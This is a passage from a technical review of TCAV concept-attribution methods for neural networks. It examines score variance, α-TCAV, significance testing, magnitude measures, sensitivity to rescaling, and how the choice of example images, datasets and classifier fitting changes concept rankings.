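Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variances of the CAV and of the sensitivity both shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of reference examples. They then measured the variance of the TCAV score by fitting 50 CAVs to different samples for each N between 10 and 300, and repeated this ten times. In many settings, the variance fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity is so close to zero that tiny changes in the CAV keep reversing its sign.

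The paper summarises the measurements with curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain with unlimited reference examples. The table converts some of these curves into standard deviations. The BERT model classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Network and layer | Logistic regression, N = 100 | Logistic regression, unlimited N | Difference of means, N = 100 | Difference of means, unlimited N |
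|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, layer 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The image scores for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" are fairly stable, but some of the text scores are not. With a standard deviation of 0.16, two runs can easily differ by 0.2.

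Borderline points may explain only part of the instability. In the fourth layer of BERT, the fitted variance of the logistic-regression CAVs also levels off, at 0.096, so their direction had not fully settled. With the difference of means, the fitted variance of the CAV fell almost to zero, and so did the variance of the score. In this layer, at least, much of the remaining instability seems to come from how the classifier is fitted.

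Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of several runs, each with a modest number of reference examples. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of runs. For a neutral concept at a layer where each run scores 0 or 1, the average of 20 runs has a standard deviation of 0.5/√20, or about 0.11, so an average of 0.6 is quite compatible with no effect.

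Schnoor and colleagues object that this uses the examples inefficiently, because smaller samples give noisier CAVs and pull the score towards 0.5. They prefer to fit one CAV to all the examples and change how the score treats sensitivities near zero.

The two papers also differ on what counts as noise. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed in their main analysis and vary only the reference examples, as analysts usually do. Schnoor and colleagues treat both as random samples. For a difference-of-means CAV, one part of the variance shrinks as the analyst adds reference examples, and another shrinks only with more concept examples. If an analyst reuses the same 50 pictures of stripes in every run, the scores can agree closely and still depend heavily on those particular pictures.

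### A smooth vote instead of a sign

α-TCAV, the method that Schnoor and colleagues propose, lets each input contribute a number between 0 and 1 instead of a 0 or a 1:

α-TCAV score = average over the class's inputs of Φ(κ·S/τ)

S is the input's conceptual sensitivity, and τ is the standard deviation of S across CAVs refitted to new samples. A clearly positive sensitivity still contributes almost 1 and a clearly negative one almost 0, but a sensitivity close to zero contributes about 0.5. The constant κ sets how sharply the contribution changes around zero, and a very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score.

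For a difference-of-means CAV, the analyst can estimate τ without refitting anything. The first step is to take the dot product of the input's gradient with each example's activations, which gives one number per example. Then

τ² = (variance of these numbers among the concept examples) / (number of concept examples) + (variance among the reference examples) / (number of reference examples)

Suppose the variance is 10 across 50 concept examples and 15 across 300 reference examples. Then τ² = 10/50 + 15/300 = 0.25, so τ = 0.5. If the sensitivity S is 0.25, then S/τ = 0.5, meaning the sensitivity is half its margin of noise. Ordinary TCAV would still count this input as 1.

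Schnoor and colleagues recommend two settings:

- With κ = 1, the contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured one. This assumes normally distributed noise and no prior reason to favour any value. In the example it is Φ(0.5), or 0.69.
- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s runs that split the same examples between them, and its variance is no larger. For s = 5, κ is 0.5 and the contribution is Φ(0.25), or 0.60.

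Relative to the first setting, a single hard vote is overconfident and an average over many small runs is underconfident. The second setting approximates that average, but its variance is about a third lower for one input and a neutral concept.

Even with the first setting, a neutral concept's score is unstable. For a single input, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12 instead of 1/4. P-values have the same distribution when there is no effect, and the two match because 1 − Φ(S/τ) is the p-value of a one-sided test of whether the true sensitivity is positive.

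α-TCAV with these settings therefore measures confidence in the direction of an effect, not the effect's size. Schnoor and colleagues describe the smooth function as taking magnitude into account, which is true only relative to the noise. As the analyst adds examples, τ shrinks, and the contribution of any nonzero sensitivity approaches 0 or 1, however small the sensitivity is.

### The experiment with birds

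Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs labelled with species and visible attributes. They froze the features of a ResNet-18 pretrained on general photographs and trained a small classifier on top. They scored ten attributes for ten species, using 40, 160 or 400 examples in total. For each setting, they fitted 250 difference-of-means CAVs to different samples, and repeated everything with three networks.

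Ordinary TCAV with one CAV was always the most variable method. α-TCAV with the second setting was the least variable, and its scores closely matched the average over five runs, as the theory predicts.

The rankings of attributes hardly changed. The rank correlation was close to 1 both between the first setting and ordinary TCAV and between the second setting and the average over runs. α-TCAV is therefore useful for showing how uncertain a score is, but it does not correct a misleading ranking. It would still rank a concept with a small but consistent effect above one with a large but less consistent effect.

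To judge accuracy, the researchers built two reference directions for each attribute. The pooled reference is the average activation for all birds with the attribute minus the average for all birds without it. Because some species have the attribute far more often than others, this direction may partly represent the species. The species-balanced reference is the same difference calculated within each species, then averaged with equal weight for every species.

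The choice considerably changed the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity, and it changed which method did best. The first setting agreed best with the pooled reference, while the second, more cautious setting generally did better against the species-balanced one. For some of the smoothed scores, the error against the species-balanced reference grew slightly with more examples, because they made the CAV a more precise estimate of the pooled direction rather than the species-balanced one.

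Smoothing and averaging do not correct this kind of error. A score can be stable and have high confidence even when the CAV represents "attributes typical of gulls" instead of "white belly". However, neither reference is known to be correct, since both are directions fitted to examples, and the experiment did not change an attribute in a picture to see how the output responded.

### What the significance test compares

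To check that a concept's scores are not due to chance, Kim and colleagues use a two-sided t-test against 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √s)

The farther t is from zero, the harder it is to explain the difference by random variation between runs. The TCAV paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests.

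The official code instead compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which separate one set of random pictures from another. Schrouff and colleagues noticed the mismatch and followed the code after consulting the original authors. When a paper reports "the TCAV significance test", the phrase may therefore refer to either version. The code's plotting function uses a threshold of 0.05 by default and does not correct for the number of concepts.

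The two versions often agree because the scores of random CAVs tend to average about 0.5. Swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, so high and low scores should balance over many pairs. In the study by Schwinghammer and colleagues, the scores of 160 random CAVs averaged 0.51 for harmless moles and 0.48 for melanomas. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) recommends judging every concept against the average random score, called the null, and reports that this average is often very close to 0.5.

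The null can be further from 0.5 if all the random CAVs share a set of pictures. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* reports each concept's effect as its average score minus the null, and gets the null from 20 runs that compare one fixed random set with other random sets. If the fixed set contained unusually dark pictures, every random CAV would point partly towards darkness, and the null might be 0.8. A concept with an average score of 0.8 would then have an effect of 0, even though its score is 0.3 away from 0.5.

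A more serious problem is that the test may accept meaningless concepts. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100% for the t-test. The paper's explanation is that the scores of meaningless CAVs do not follow a normal distribution, and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary.

Reusing the concept examples probably makes this worse. Suppose the "concept" is just 50 random pictures, every run reuses them with 50 new random pictures as reference examples, and the CAV is the difference of means. For one input, the sensitivity in run r is then

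S = A − B(r)

where A is the dot product of the gradient with the concept pictures' mean activations, and B(r) is the same for the reference pictures. Both come from random pictures, so neither tends to be larger. But A stays the same in every run. If A happens to be larger than 80% of the values that B can take, the average score approaches 0.8 as the number of runs grows.

A is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so the average score of this meaningless concept could settle anywhere between 0 and 1. With enough runs, almost any of these values differs significantly from 0.5. At a layer where the gradient is the same for every picture, this model gives a false positive rate of 57% with 20 runs and 91% with 500, when the threshold should allow only 5%. More runs make the test worse because the estimate of the average becomes more precise, while the random variation from choosing the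 50 concept pictures stays the same.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* replaces the t-test with a permutation test. It shuffles the labels that mark which examples belong to the concept, refits the CAV, and repeats this up to 500 times to build a baseline of meaningless CAVs. Because each shuffle puts different pictures into the concept group, the baseline includes the chance variation that comes from the choice of concept examples. Testing several layers requires more shuffles, so that the test can still detect real effects after a correction for multiple tests. Another remedy is to draw new concept examples for each run, as the melanoma study did, but this requires a large pool. That study had between 142 and 448 pictures per concept and used 60 at a time.

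### Why significance is not importance

Even a valid test shows only that a concept's scores differ from chance, and the result depends partly on how many runs the analyst does. Suppose a concept's scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The p-value is about 0.5 with 20 runs and about 0.001 with 500 runs, although the concept is equally important in both cases.

Unimportant concepts can therefore pass the significance test, as colour did in the bars experiment by Schrouff and colleagues. So many concepts can also pass that the test doesn't help rank them. Schwinghammer and colleagues found that 78.1% of their TCAV results differed significantly from the random baseline. In Li's example, both "striped" and "zigzagged" pass for the class "zebra", but this doesn't show which concept matters more.

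Important concepts can also fail the significance test. If a concept has a sensitivity of +3 for half of the inputs and −3 for the other half, its score is 0.5, so it will fail a test against 0.5 even though it strongly affects every prediction. A concept may also fail because its effect is weak and the analyst had too few examples or runs to detect it.

If one concept passes the significance test and another fails, that doesn't show that the two concepts differ. With a threshold of 0.05, a concept with a p-value of 0.04 passes and one with a p-value of 0.06 fails, even though their average scores can be as close as 0.62 and 0.61. Showing that the two scores differ requires a test of the difference itself.

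## Can raw sensitivities be compared instead?

Even a sound test of the difference between two TCAV scores only compares how often the sensitivities are positive. To learn which concept has the larger effect, an analyst could compare the sizes of the sensitivities, an option Kim and colleagues left open. These sizes are hard to compare because a sensitivity is a rate per unit of distance in the layer's activations, and one unit may be a large change in one concept and a very small change in another.

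### Magnitude scores in use

The simplest magnitude score is the mean of the conceptual sensitivities over a class's inputs. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for methods that estimate how concepts affect language models, uses the sensitivities instead of counting their signs. It compares them with differences between probabilities, so it first applies tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Tanh barely changes sensitivities near zero, but it turns both 4 and 10 into almost exactly 1.

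Captum, Meta's library of explanation methods, reports a "magnitude" next to the usual count. Its documentation gives this formula:

magnitude = (sum of the positive sensitivities) / (sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities)

The code, however, returns the plain mean. If nine pictures have a sensitivity of +0.2 and one has −5, the documented ratio is 1.8/6.8, or 0.26, while the mean is −0.32. The ratio is a count in which larger sensitivities weigh more, so a concept with only positive sensitivities gets a ratio of 1, however small they are.

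Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial, shows how much the mean can vary. It fits a CAV for stripes against each of two sets of random pictures, then scores 50 zebra pictures at three layers of the network GoogLeNet:

| Layer | TCAV score, random set 0 | Magnitude, random set 0 | TCAV score, random set 1 | Magnitude, random set 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inception4c | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 1.97 |
| inception4d | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
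| inception4e | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

Changing the random pictures at inception4d halves the magnitude but leaves the TCAV score at 1.00. Part of the drop in magnitude may come from the length of the CAV, because Captum's default classifier returns its weights without scaling them to length 1. A support vector machine that separates two tight groups of points has weights of length 2/d, where d is the distance between the groups. A concept whose examples differ greatly from the reference examples therefore gets a short CAV, which lowers the concept's magnitude and can distort a ranking.

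Martin kept the count but raised the bar for a picture to be included. At a late layer of Inception v3, "dotted" and "striped" had the same TCAV score for zebras. The score for "striped" also stayed the same when he replaced the zebra pictures with noise, although the sensitivities were distributed very differently. He therefore proposed a modified score, the fraction of inputs with a sensitivity above a threshold λ. Setting λ to 0.05 removed nearly all the noise in this example and lost no signal. He also suggested a way to calculate the threshold:

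λ = (mean sensitivity to random CAVs) + 2 × (standard deviation of those sensitivities)

Martin estimated both from 20 random CAVs and 150 zebra pictures. He argues that a score of 0.3 would be significant with such a threshold, whereas an ordinary TCAV score of 0.3 probably isn't.

The threshold removes very small effects but doesn't rank the remaining ones. In the toy layer, the sensitivities of 4 for stripes and 0.1 for grass are both above 0.05, so both concepts still score 1.0. The threshold also may not remove every meaningless CAV. If the gradient is nearly the same for all the pictures, a random CAV whose sensitivity exceeds λ for one picture will have a sensitivity above λ for almost all of them.

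Some concepts come in degrees, such as the size of cell nuclei. For these, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, use linear regression to find the direction in which a measurement increases. They compute the sensitivity of the predicted probability along this direction and define a relevance score:

Br = R² × (mean of the sensitivities) / (standard deviation of the sensitivities)

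R² is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression explains. Every concept's Br is then divided by the largest absolute Br, so the strongest concept always gets 1 or −1.

They tested this on a network that detects tumours in patches of lymph node tissue. For "contrast", a measure of nuclear texture, the TCAV score was 0.75 and Br was 0.25. For "correlation", another texture measure, the TCAV score was 0.1 and Br was −1. Br also did better with the Euler coefficient, a shape measure that the network did not encode reliably. The TCAV scores for this coefficient differed significantly from 0.5 (p = 0.01), while Br was close to 0 (p = 1.0).

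Br doesn't depend on the length of the concept vector, because doubling the vector doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of the sensitivities. But it measures consistency more than size. With equal R², sensitivities that average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.001 give a Br five times as high as sensitivities that average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5.

At the last hidden layer of a two-class network, Br does not reflect the size of the sensitivities. Each sensitivity there is p(1 − p) times a constant for the concept, where p is the picture's predicted probability. When we divide the mean by the standard deviation, the constant cancels, leaving only its sign. So the size of Br differs between concepts only because of R², which measures how well the layer encodes each concept. Dividing by the largest value also means that including one very strong concept in the test shrinks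 the scores of all the others.

Xplique and PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* return only the fraction of positive sensitivities. A further complication, noted in the PyTorch Concepts documentation, is that the official TCAV code differentiates the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the class's probability) instead of the class score.

Whether software differentiates the class score or the logarithm of the probability matters much more for the magnitudes of sensitivities than for their signs. If a step raises only the class score for "zebra", the log-probability of "zebra" rises 1 − p times as fast, where p is the probability the model assigns to "zebra". This factor is 0.5 for a picture with p = 0.5 and 0.01 for one with p = 0.99, so a mean of log-probability sensitivities gives the uncertain picture fifty times the weight of the confident one. Martin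 built on the official code, which differentiates the log-probability, so his threshold of 0.05 may not carry over to software that differentiates the class score.

### The unit problem

Schrouff and colleagues explain that TCAV keeps only the signs because the scale of the sensitivities is unknown in advance. The toy layer shows why the scale matters for a ranking. Its class score is h = 4·a1 + 0.1·a2, and the CAVs for stripes and grass are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now divide a2 by 100 and multiply its outgoing weight by 100:

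h = 4·a1 + 10·(a2/100)

Every picture gets the same class score as before. The CAV for grass, scaled to length 1, is still (0, 1). But the sensitivity to grass has risen from 0.1 to 10, above the sensitivity of 4 for stripes, because one unit along the CAV now stands for a hundred times as much grass.

Training does not rule out such differences in scale. In a ReLU network, we can divide a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100 without changing the network's output. Ranking the same concepts by raw sensitivity can therefore give opposite orders in two networks that behave identically.

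*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a model's output rises by 0.1 per unit of one concept and by 1 per unit of another. A hidden layer shrinks the first concept by a factor of 100. At that layer, the usual formula with a CAV of length 1 gives a sensitivity of 10 for the first concept and 1 for the second, so the weaker concept ranks first.

### What survives a change of scale

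The general rule follows from the chain rule alone, though this derivation does not come from a published paper. Suppose we multiply each activation aᵢ by a positive number dᵢ and adjust the next layer so that the class score stays the same. The gradient entry gᵢ for that activation then becomes gᵢ/dᵢ, because one unit of the new activation is 1/dᵢ units of the old one.

For a difference-of-means CAV that keeps its original length, both means are multiplied by dᵢ, so each entry vᵢ becomes dᵢ·vᵢ. The sensitivity is then

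sum of (gᵢ/dᵢ)·(dᵢ·vᵢ) = sum of gᵢ·vᵢ

which is the same as before. In the toy layer, the striped pictures differ from the reference pictures by (2, 0), so the sensitivity to stripes is 4·2 = 8. Suppose the grass pictures differ by (0, 30). The sensitivity to grass is 0.1·30 = 3 in the original network and 10·0.3 = 3 in the rescaled one.

Scaling the CAV to length 1 removes this property, because it divides by a length that is 30 in one network and 0.3 in the other. It doesn't change the sign of any sensitivity, so with a difference-of-means CAV, the rescaling changes the mean sensitivity but not the TCAV score.

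A classifier's weights behave differently. To draw the same boundary in the rescaled activations, each weight wᵢ has to become wᵢ/dᵢ. The sensitivity is then

sum of (gᵢ/dᵢ)·(wᵢ/dᵢ) = sum of gᵢ·wᵢ/dᵢ²

Rescaling an activation can change even the sign of the sensitivity. For example, a gradient of (2, −1) and weights of (1, 1) give a sensitivity of 2 − 1 = +1. Dividing the second activation by 10 changes the gradient to (2, −10) and the weights to (1, 10), so the sensitivity becomes 2 − 100 = −98. The sign still flips if the weights are scaled to length 1, with the sensitivity going from about 0.7 to about −9.8. If every picture has this gradient, the TCAV score drops from 1.0 to 0, although the network and the classifier's decisions are unchanged.

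The sign can flip only if some of the products gᵢ·wᵢ are positive and others negative, which is likely in a layer with thousands of activations. The example also assumes that the classifier finds the same boundary again. A support vector machine, or any classifier with a penalty on large weights, would generally find a different one, because the margin and the penalty depend on the scale of the activations.

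The two kinds of CAV behave differently because they have different units. A difference of means is in units of activation, so multiplying it by a gradient, which is class score per unit of activation, gives a change in class score. A classifier's weight is in classifier output per unit of activation, so multiplying it by the gradient does not give a change in class score.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes the direction in which the concept changes the activations, given by the difference of means, from the direction in which to detect it, given by a classifier's weights. The two coincide only if the remaining variation in the activations is the same in every direction. Pahde and colleagues warn that CAVs from support vector machines may produce arbitrary TCAV scores.

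Bai and colleagues correct the scale by dividing by the squared length of the weights:

concept gradient = (sum of gᵢ·wᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ²)

This is the change in the model's output along the shortest step that raises the concept's value by 1. In their example it gives the correct rates, 0.1 and 1, because each concept lies along a single activation. When a concept involves several activations, the shortest step depends on how each one is scaled. For the gradient of (2, −1) and weights of (1, 1), the formula gives 0.5 before the rescaling and about −0.97 after it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how the network represents its input.

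They also doubt that extreme differences in scale are common in well-trained networks. On bird photographs with 112 possible attributes, they ranked the attributes for each picture and checked what share of the bird's actual attributes were in the top 30. The share was about 98% without normalisation and with every way of normalising a single concept's vector. This suggests that the length of the vectors is not a serious problem, but they did not rescale individual activations. A method can also score well on this test by finding attributes that the bird has, whether or not the network relied on them.

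### Three ways to choose a unit

A magnitude score needs a meaningful step size for each concept. An analyst can base it on the distance between the concept examples and the reference examples, the typical variation among pictures, or the noise in the estimate. These choices give different scores and can rank the same two concepts differently.

Using the distance between the examples means multiplying the gradient by the unnormalized difference between the mean activations of the concept examples and the reference examples. The result estimates how much the class score would change if a picture's activations moved by that difference. It is in units of class score, and rescaling the activations does not change it.

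The gradient may change over a long step, so it is safer to compute h(a + v) − h(a) directly, where v is the difference of means. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* also replaces the derivative with a finite step along the CAV, so its results depend explicitly on the step size. Both methods measure the effect of adding the concept, so saturation can still hide a concept that the picture already contains.

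This score depends on the choice of examples. Close-ups of striped fabric may contain far more of the concept than any zebra does, which lengthens the step. The step is shorter when the concept is common in the reference pictures. For example, if 30% of the reference pictures show grass, and that grass is typical of the concept examples, the difference of means is only 70% of the difference between pictures with grass and pictures without it.

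To use the typical variation among pictures, the analyst measures each picture's position along a CAV of length 1, takes the standard deviation of these positions, and multiplies it by S. The result estimates how much the class score would change if a picture had one standard deviation more of the concept. It suits an analyst who wants to know which concepts make the class score differ from picture to picture.

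The length of a one-standard-deviation step depends on the choice of pictures. Nearly all zebras have stripes, so stripes may vary little among zebra pictures but a lot among pictures of all animals. Steps are also short for rare concepts. For a concept that is either present or absent, one standard deviation is half the full difference if the concept appears in half of the pictures, but only a tenth if it appears in 1% of them.

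Multiplying the sensitivity by the standard deviation along the CAV doesn't fully solve the unit problem either. Suppose a1 and a2 vary independently among the zebra pictures, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 25. For "savannah", with a difference-of-means CAV of (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2.48·20 = 49.6 in the original toy layer. After we divide a2 by 100 and refit the CAV, the score falls to about 2.1. The analyst can prevent this change by dividing every activation by its own standard deviation before fitting the CAV and computing the gradient, which gives a score of about 2.1 for both versions of the network.

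We can divide S by its estimation noise τ, the standard deviation of S across refitted CAVs. Schnoor and colleagues use this ratio, S/τ, in α-TCAV. If the CAV is a difference of means, rescaling doesn't change this ratio either, but like α-TCAV it measures how certain the sign is, not how large the effect is. Br instead divides by the spread of the sensitivities across pictures.

In the toy layer, suppose the class score has a variance of 10 within every set of examples. If the analyst has 50 concept examples and 50 reference examples for stripes, τ is √(10/50 + 10/50), or 0.63. With 500 of each for grass, τ is 0.2. The table compares the resulting scores:

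| Score | Stripes | Grass | What the number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| S with a CAV of length 1 | 4 | 0.1 | Change in class score per unit of distance |
| The same, after dividing a2 by 100 | 4 | 10 | Change in class score per unit of distance |
| Step from the reference mean to the concept mean | 8 | 3 | Change in class score from adding a typical example's worth of the concept |
| Step of one standard deviation | 2 | 2.5 | Change in class score from typical variation among the zebra pictures |
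| S divided by estimation noise | 12.6 | 15 | Certainty about the sign |

Stripes rank first by the step between means, because a typical striped picture differs from the reference pictures by enough to raise the class score by 8. Grass ranks first by the one-standard-deviation step, because the amount of grass varies so much among the zebra pictures. Both rankings can be right, since they measure different things about the network. In the last row, however, grass leads only because it has more examples. With 50 of each, as for stripes, its score would be 4.7.

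## How do the examples, the fitting method and the layer change a ranking?

Whatever unit an analyst picks, the score is computed from a CAV, which depends on the example pictures, the fitting method and the layer. Changing any of these can alter the ranking of the concepts even if the network stays the same.

### The concept images

In the toy layer, where h = 4·a1 + 0.1·a2, the CAV for stripes is (1, 0) and the CAV for savannah is (0.6, 0.8). Stripes rank first, with a sensitivity of 4, compared with 2.48 for savannah. The CAV for stripes came from pictures that differ from the reference pictures only in a1, as close-ups of striped fabric might.

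Suppose the analyst instead uses photographs of striped animals in the wild. These photographs also show a lot of grass, so their average activations are (3, 12), while the reference pictures still average (1, 2). The difference is (2, 10), or about (0.20, 0.98) after scaling to length 1. The sensitivity to "stripes" drops to 0.88, so savannah now ranks first.

Both concepts keep a TCAV score of 1.0 here, but the score for stripes could also change if grass counted strongly enough against the class. If the class score were 4·a1 − a2, the sensitivity to stripes would be 4 with the fabric pictures and about −0.2 with the wildlife photographs, so the TCAV score would drop from 1.0 to 0.

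Reference pictures that show the same landscapes without striped animals solve the problem. They average (1, 12), so the difference is (2, 0) again.

The position of the concept within the example pictures can also affect its score. *Explaining Explainability* tests this with Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each picture contains four objects that vary in shape, colour and texture. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs from pictures with stripes on the left scored high, while CAVs from pictures with stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. Both results are correct, since the class depends on position. But an analyst whose examples all happened to have stripes on the right might conclude that stripes don't matter to this class.

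This happened by accident with a melanoma classifier in the same paper. The CAV for "dark borders", a black strip at the edge of some skin photographs, mostly represented strips along the top. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the CAVs more accurate, and their scores became significant in more layers.

### The reference images

The choice of reference pictures also affected the accuracy of the CAVs for the melanoma classifier. With random skin photographs as references, CAVs for medical signs such as irregular streaks classified new pictures with only 50 to 65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the references were limited to photographs in which experts had marked the sign as absent.

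However, the more accurate CAVs did not seem to represent the right concepts. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures", and zero or negative similarity with all the others. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.) One would expect regular and irregular structures to point away from each other. *Explaining Explainability* suggests that they look alike because they share their reference pictures. If r is the mean activation of pictures without vascular structures, the two differences of means are

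(mean of regular) − r and (mean of irregular) − r

Both vectors contain −r, so they point from "no vascular structures" towards "some vascular structures". To test whether the network responds to irregularity, an analyst would need regular structures as the references.

The TCAV scores looked much the same with both kinds of reference pictures, but this agreement doesn't show that the scores are right. The paper concludes that neither set of medical CAVs gives meaningful scores. The first set barely detects the concepts, and the second seems to detect something else.

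### The dataset that supplies the examples

Analysts often take both kinds of pictures from an existing collection with concept labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the collection matters. They used two parts of the Broden collection, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures), to explain the same network, a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene.

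For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets, they fitted one CAV with each dataset by logistic regression at the penultimate layer. The CAVs detected their concepts well. Their average AUC, a measure of accuracy for which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, was 92.0 with ADE20k and 88.1 with Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular:

| Concept | Cosine similarity | AUC, Pascal | AUC, ADE20k |
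|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8 | 92.6 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.087 | 88.1 | 92.0 |

At this layer, a CAV's TCAV score is 1 or 0 depending on the sign of its dot product with the gradient. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, two CAVs with a cosine similarity of 0.087 would get the same score only 53% of the time. Real gradients aren't random, so the true agreement may well be higher. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs but not their scores.

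They did compare rankings for a simpler method, which approximates the network's predictions with a weighted sum of concept labels and ranks concepts by weight. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

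Pascal and ADE20k differ in how often a concept appears and in what appears with it. Dogs are in 12.0% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room. A classifier trained to find beds can therefore use different clues in each dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset that resembles the network's training data. To check this, they retrained only the network's last layer on each dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k seems to be the better choice for this network, though still far from a perfect match.

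### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms, it is implausible that a network recognises a bedroom by first recognising the bed, although people usually interpret a score for "bed" in the class "bedroom" that way. They measured difficulty with normalised average precision, which shows how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above those without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the 365 scene classes. On the bird dataset CUB, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

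They then looked at the five concepts that another method, IBD, ranked highest for each of ten scenes. For every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom" (43.3% precision): toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. The figures for scenes come from a network trained to recognise scenes, while those for concepts come from linear classifiers, some trained on little more than ten positive examples, on top of a network trained for something else. A network could therefore represent toilets better than such a classifier can detect them.

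Differences in how hard concepts are to learn can distort a TCAV ranking. A harder concept tends to have a noisier CAV, and noise pulls its average score towards 0.5. If toilets and screen doors mattered equally to the bathroom class, toilets would probably still get the higher score because their CAV is easier to fit. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This makes the ranking fairer but can exclude a concept that the network relies on.

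### Why a classifier's CAV turns away from the concept

The fitting method can change the CAV's direction even when the examples stay the same. Things unrelated to the concept, such as lighting, can also affect the activations. A linear classifier separates the two groups of pictures better if its weights tilt away from these distractors.

Pahde and colleagues work this out for two activations. The concept raises a1 by 1 and leaves a2 alone, so its true direction is (1, 0). A distractor of random strength moves the activations along the direction (sin τ, cos τ), and each activation also has independent noise with variance σ². Among the weight vectors of the form (1, w), all of which keep the two groups 1 apart, the variation within the groups is smallest when

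w = −(sin τ · cos τ) / (σ² + cos² τ)

If τ is 45° and σ² is 0.1, then w = −0.5/0.6, or about −0.83. The variance within each group is 0.6 with the weights (1, 0) but only about 0.18 with the weights (1, −0.83). Fitting the classifier therefore favors the second set of weights, although they point 40° away from the concept. The difference of means stays at (1, 0), apart from sampling noise, because the distractor is equally common in both groups.

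This can change a ranking if the class score also responds to the distractor. With a gradient of (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 for the difference of means and 1 − 1.67 = −0.67 for the classifier's weights. If every picture in the class has this gradient, the concept's TCAV score is 1 with the difference of means and 0 with the classifier's weights. Switching from the first method to the second would move the concept from the top of the ranking to the bottom, while a concept without a distractor would keep its score.

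Pahde and colleagues also tested a concept that the model does not respond to. As they rotated the distractor, the sensitivity computed from the difference of means stayed at 0, while the sensitivity computed from the classifier changed with the angle.

### Tests of the fitting methods

To test real networks, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into pictures. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They took the change in activations between the original and altered versions of each picture as the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the CAV from a support vector machine (SVM), although the SVM was better at separating the pictures. Rescaling the activations first helped the classifiers, but the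 difference of means was still closer to the true direction.

This test somewhat favours the difference of means, because it also defines the true direction as a difference in activations. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained the networks further, with a penalty on sensitivity to the CAV, to stop them using the timestamp. If the CAV is right, accuracy should recover on pictures that all carry a timestamp. For VGG16, this accuracy rose from 28% before the correction to between 30% and 37% with four types of classifier, and to 69% with the difference of means. But for a ResNet-18 on the brightened X-rays, logistic regression gave higher accuracy than the difference of means (74% compared with 67%).

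For TCAV itself, they used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds. They defined ten classes by one part each, such as a particular yellow beak or a red wing of a particular shape, and chose all the other parts at random. A network can recognise a class only by its defining part, so the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. They measured the distance from 0.5 in the last convolutional layer and averaged it over the ten classes:

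| CAV | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Classifiers (lasso, logistic, ridge, SVM) | Lower | 0.5 | Lower |

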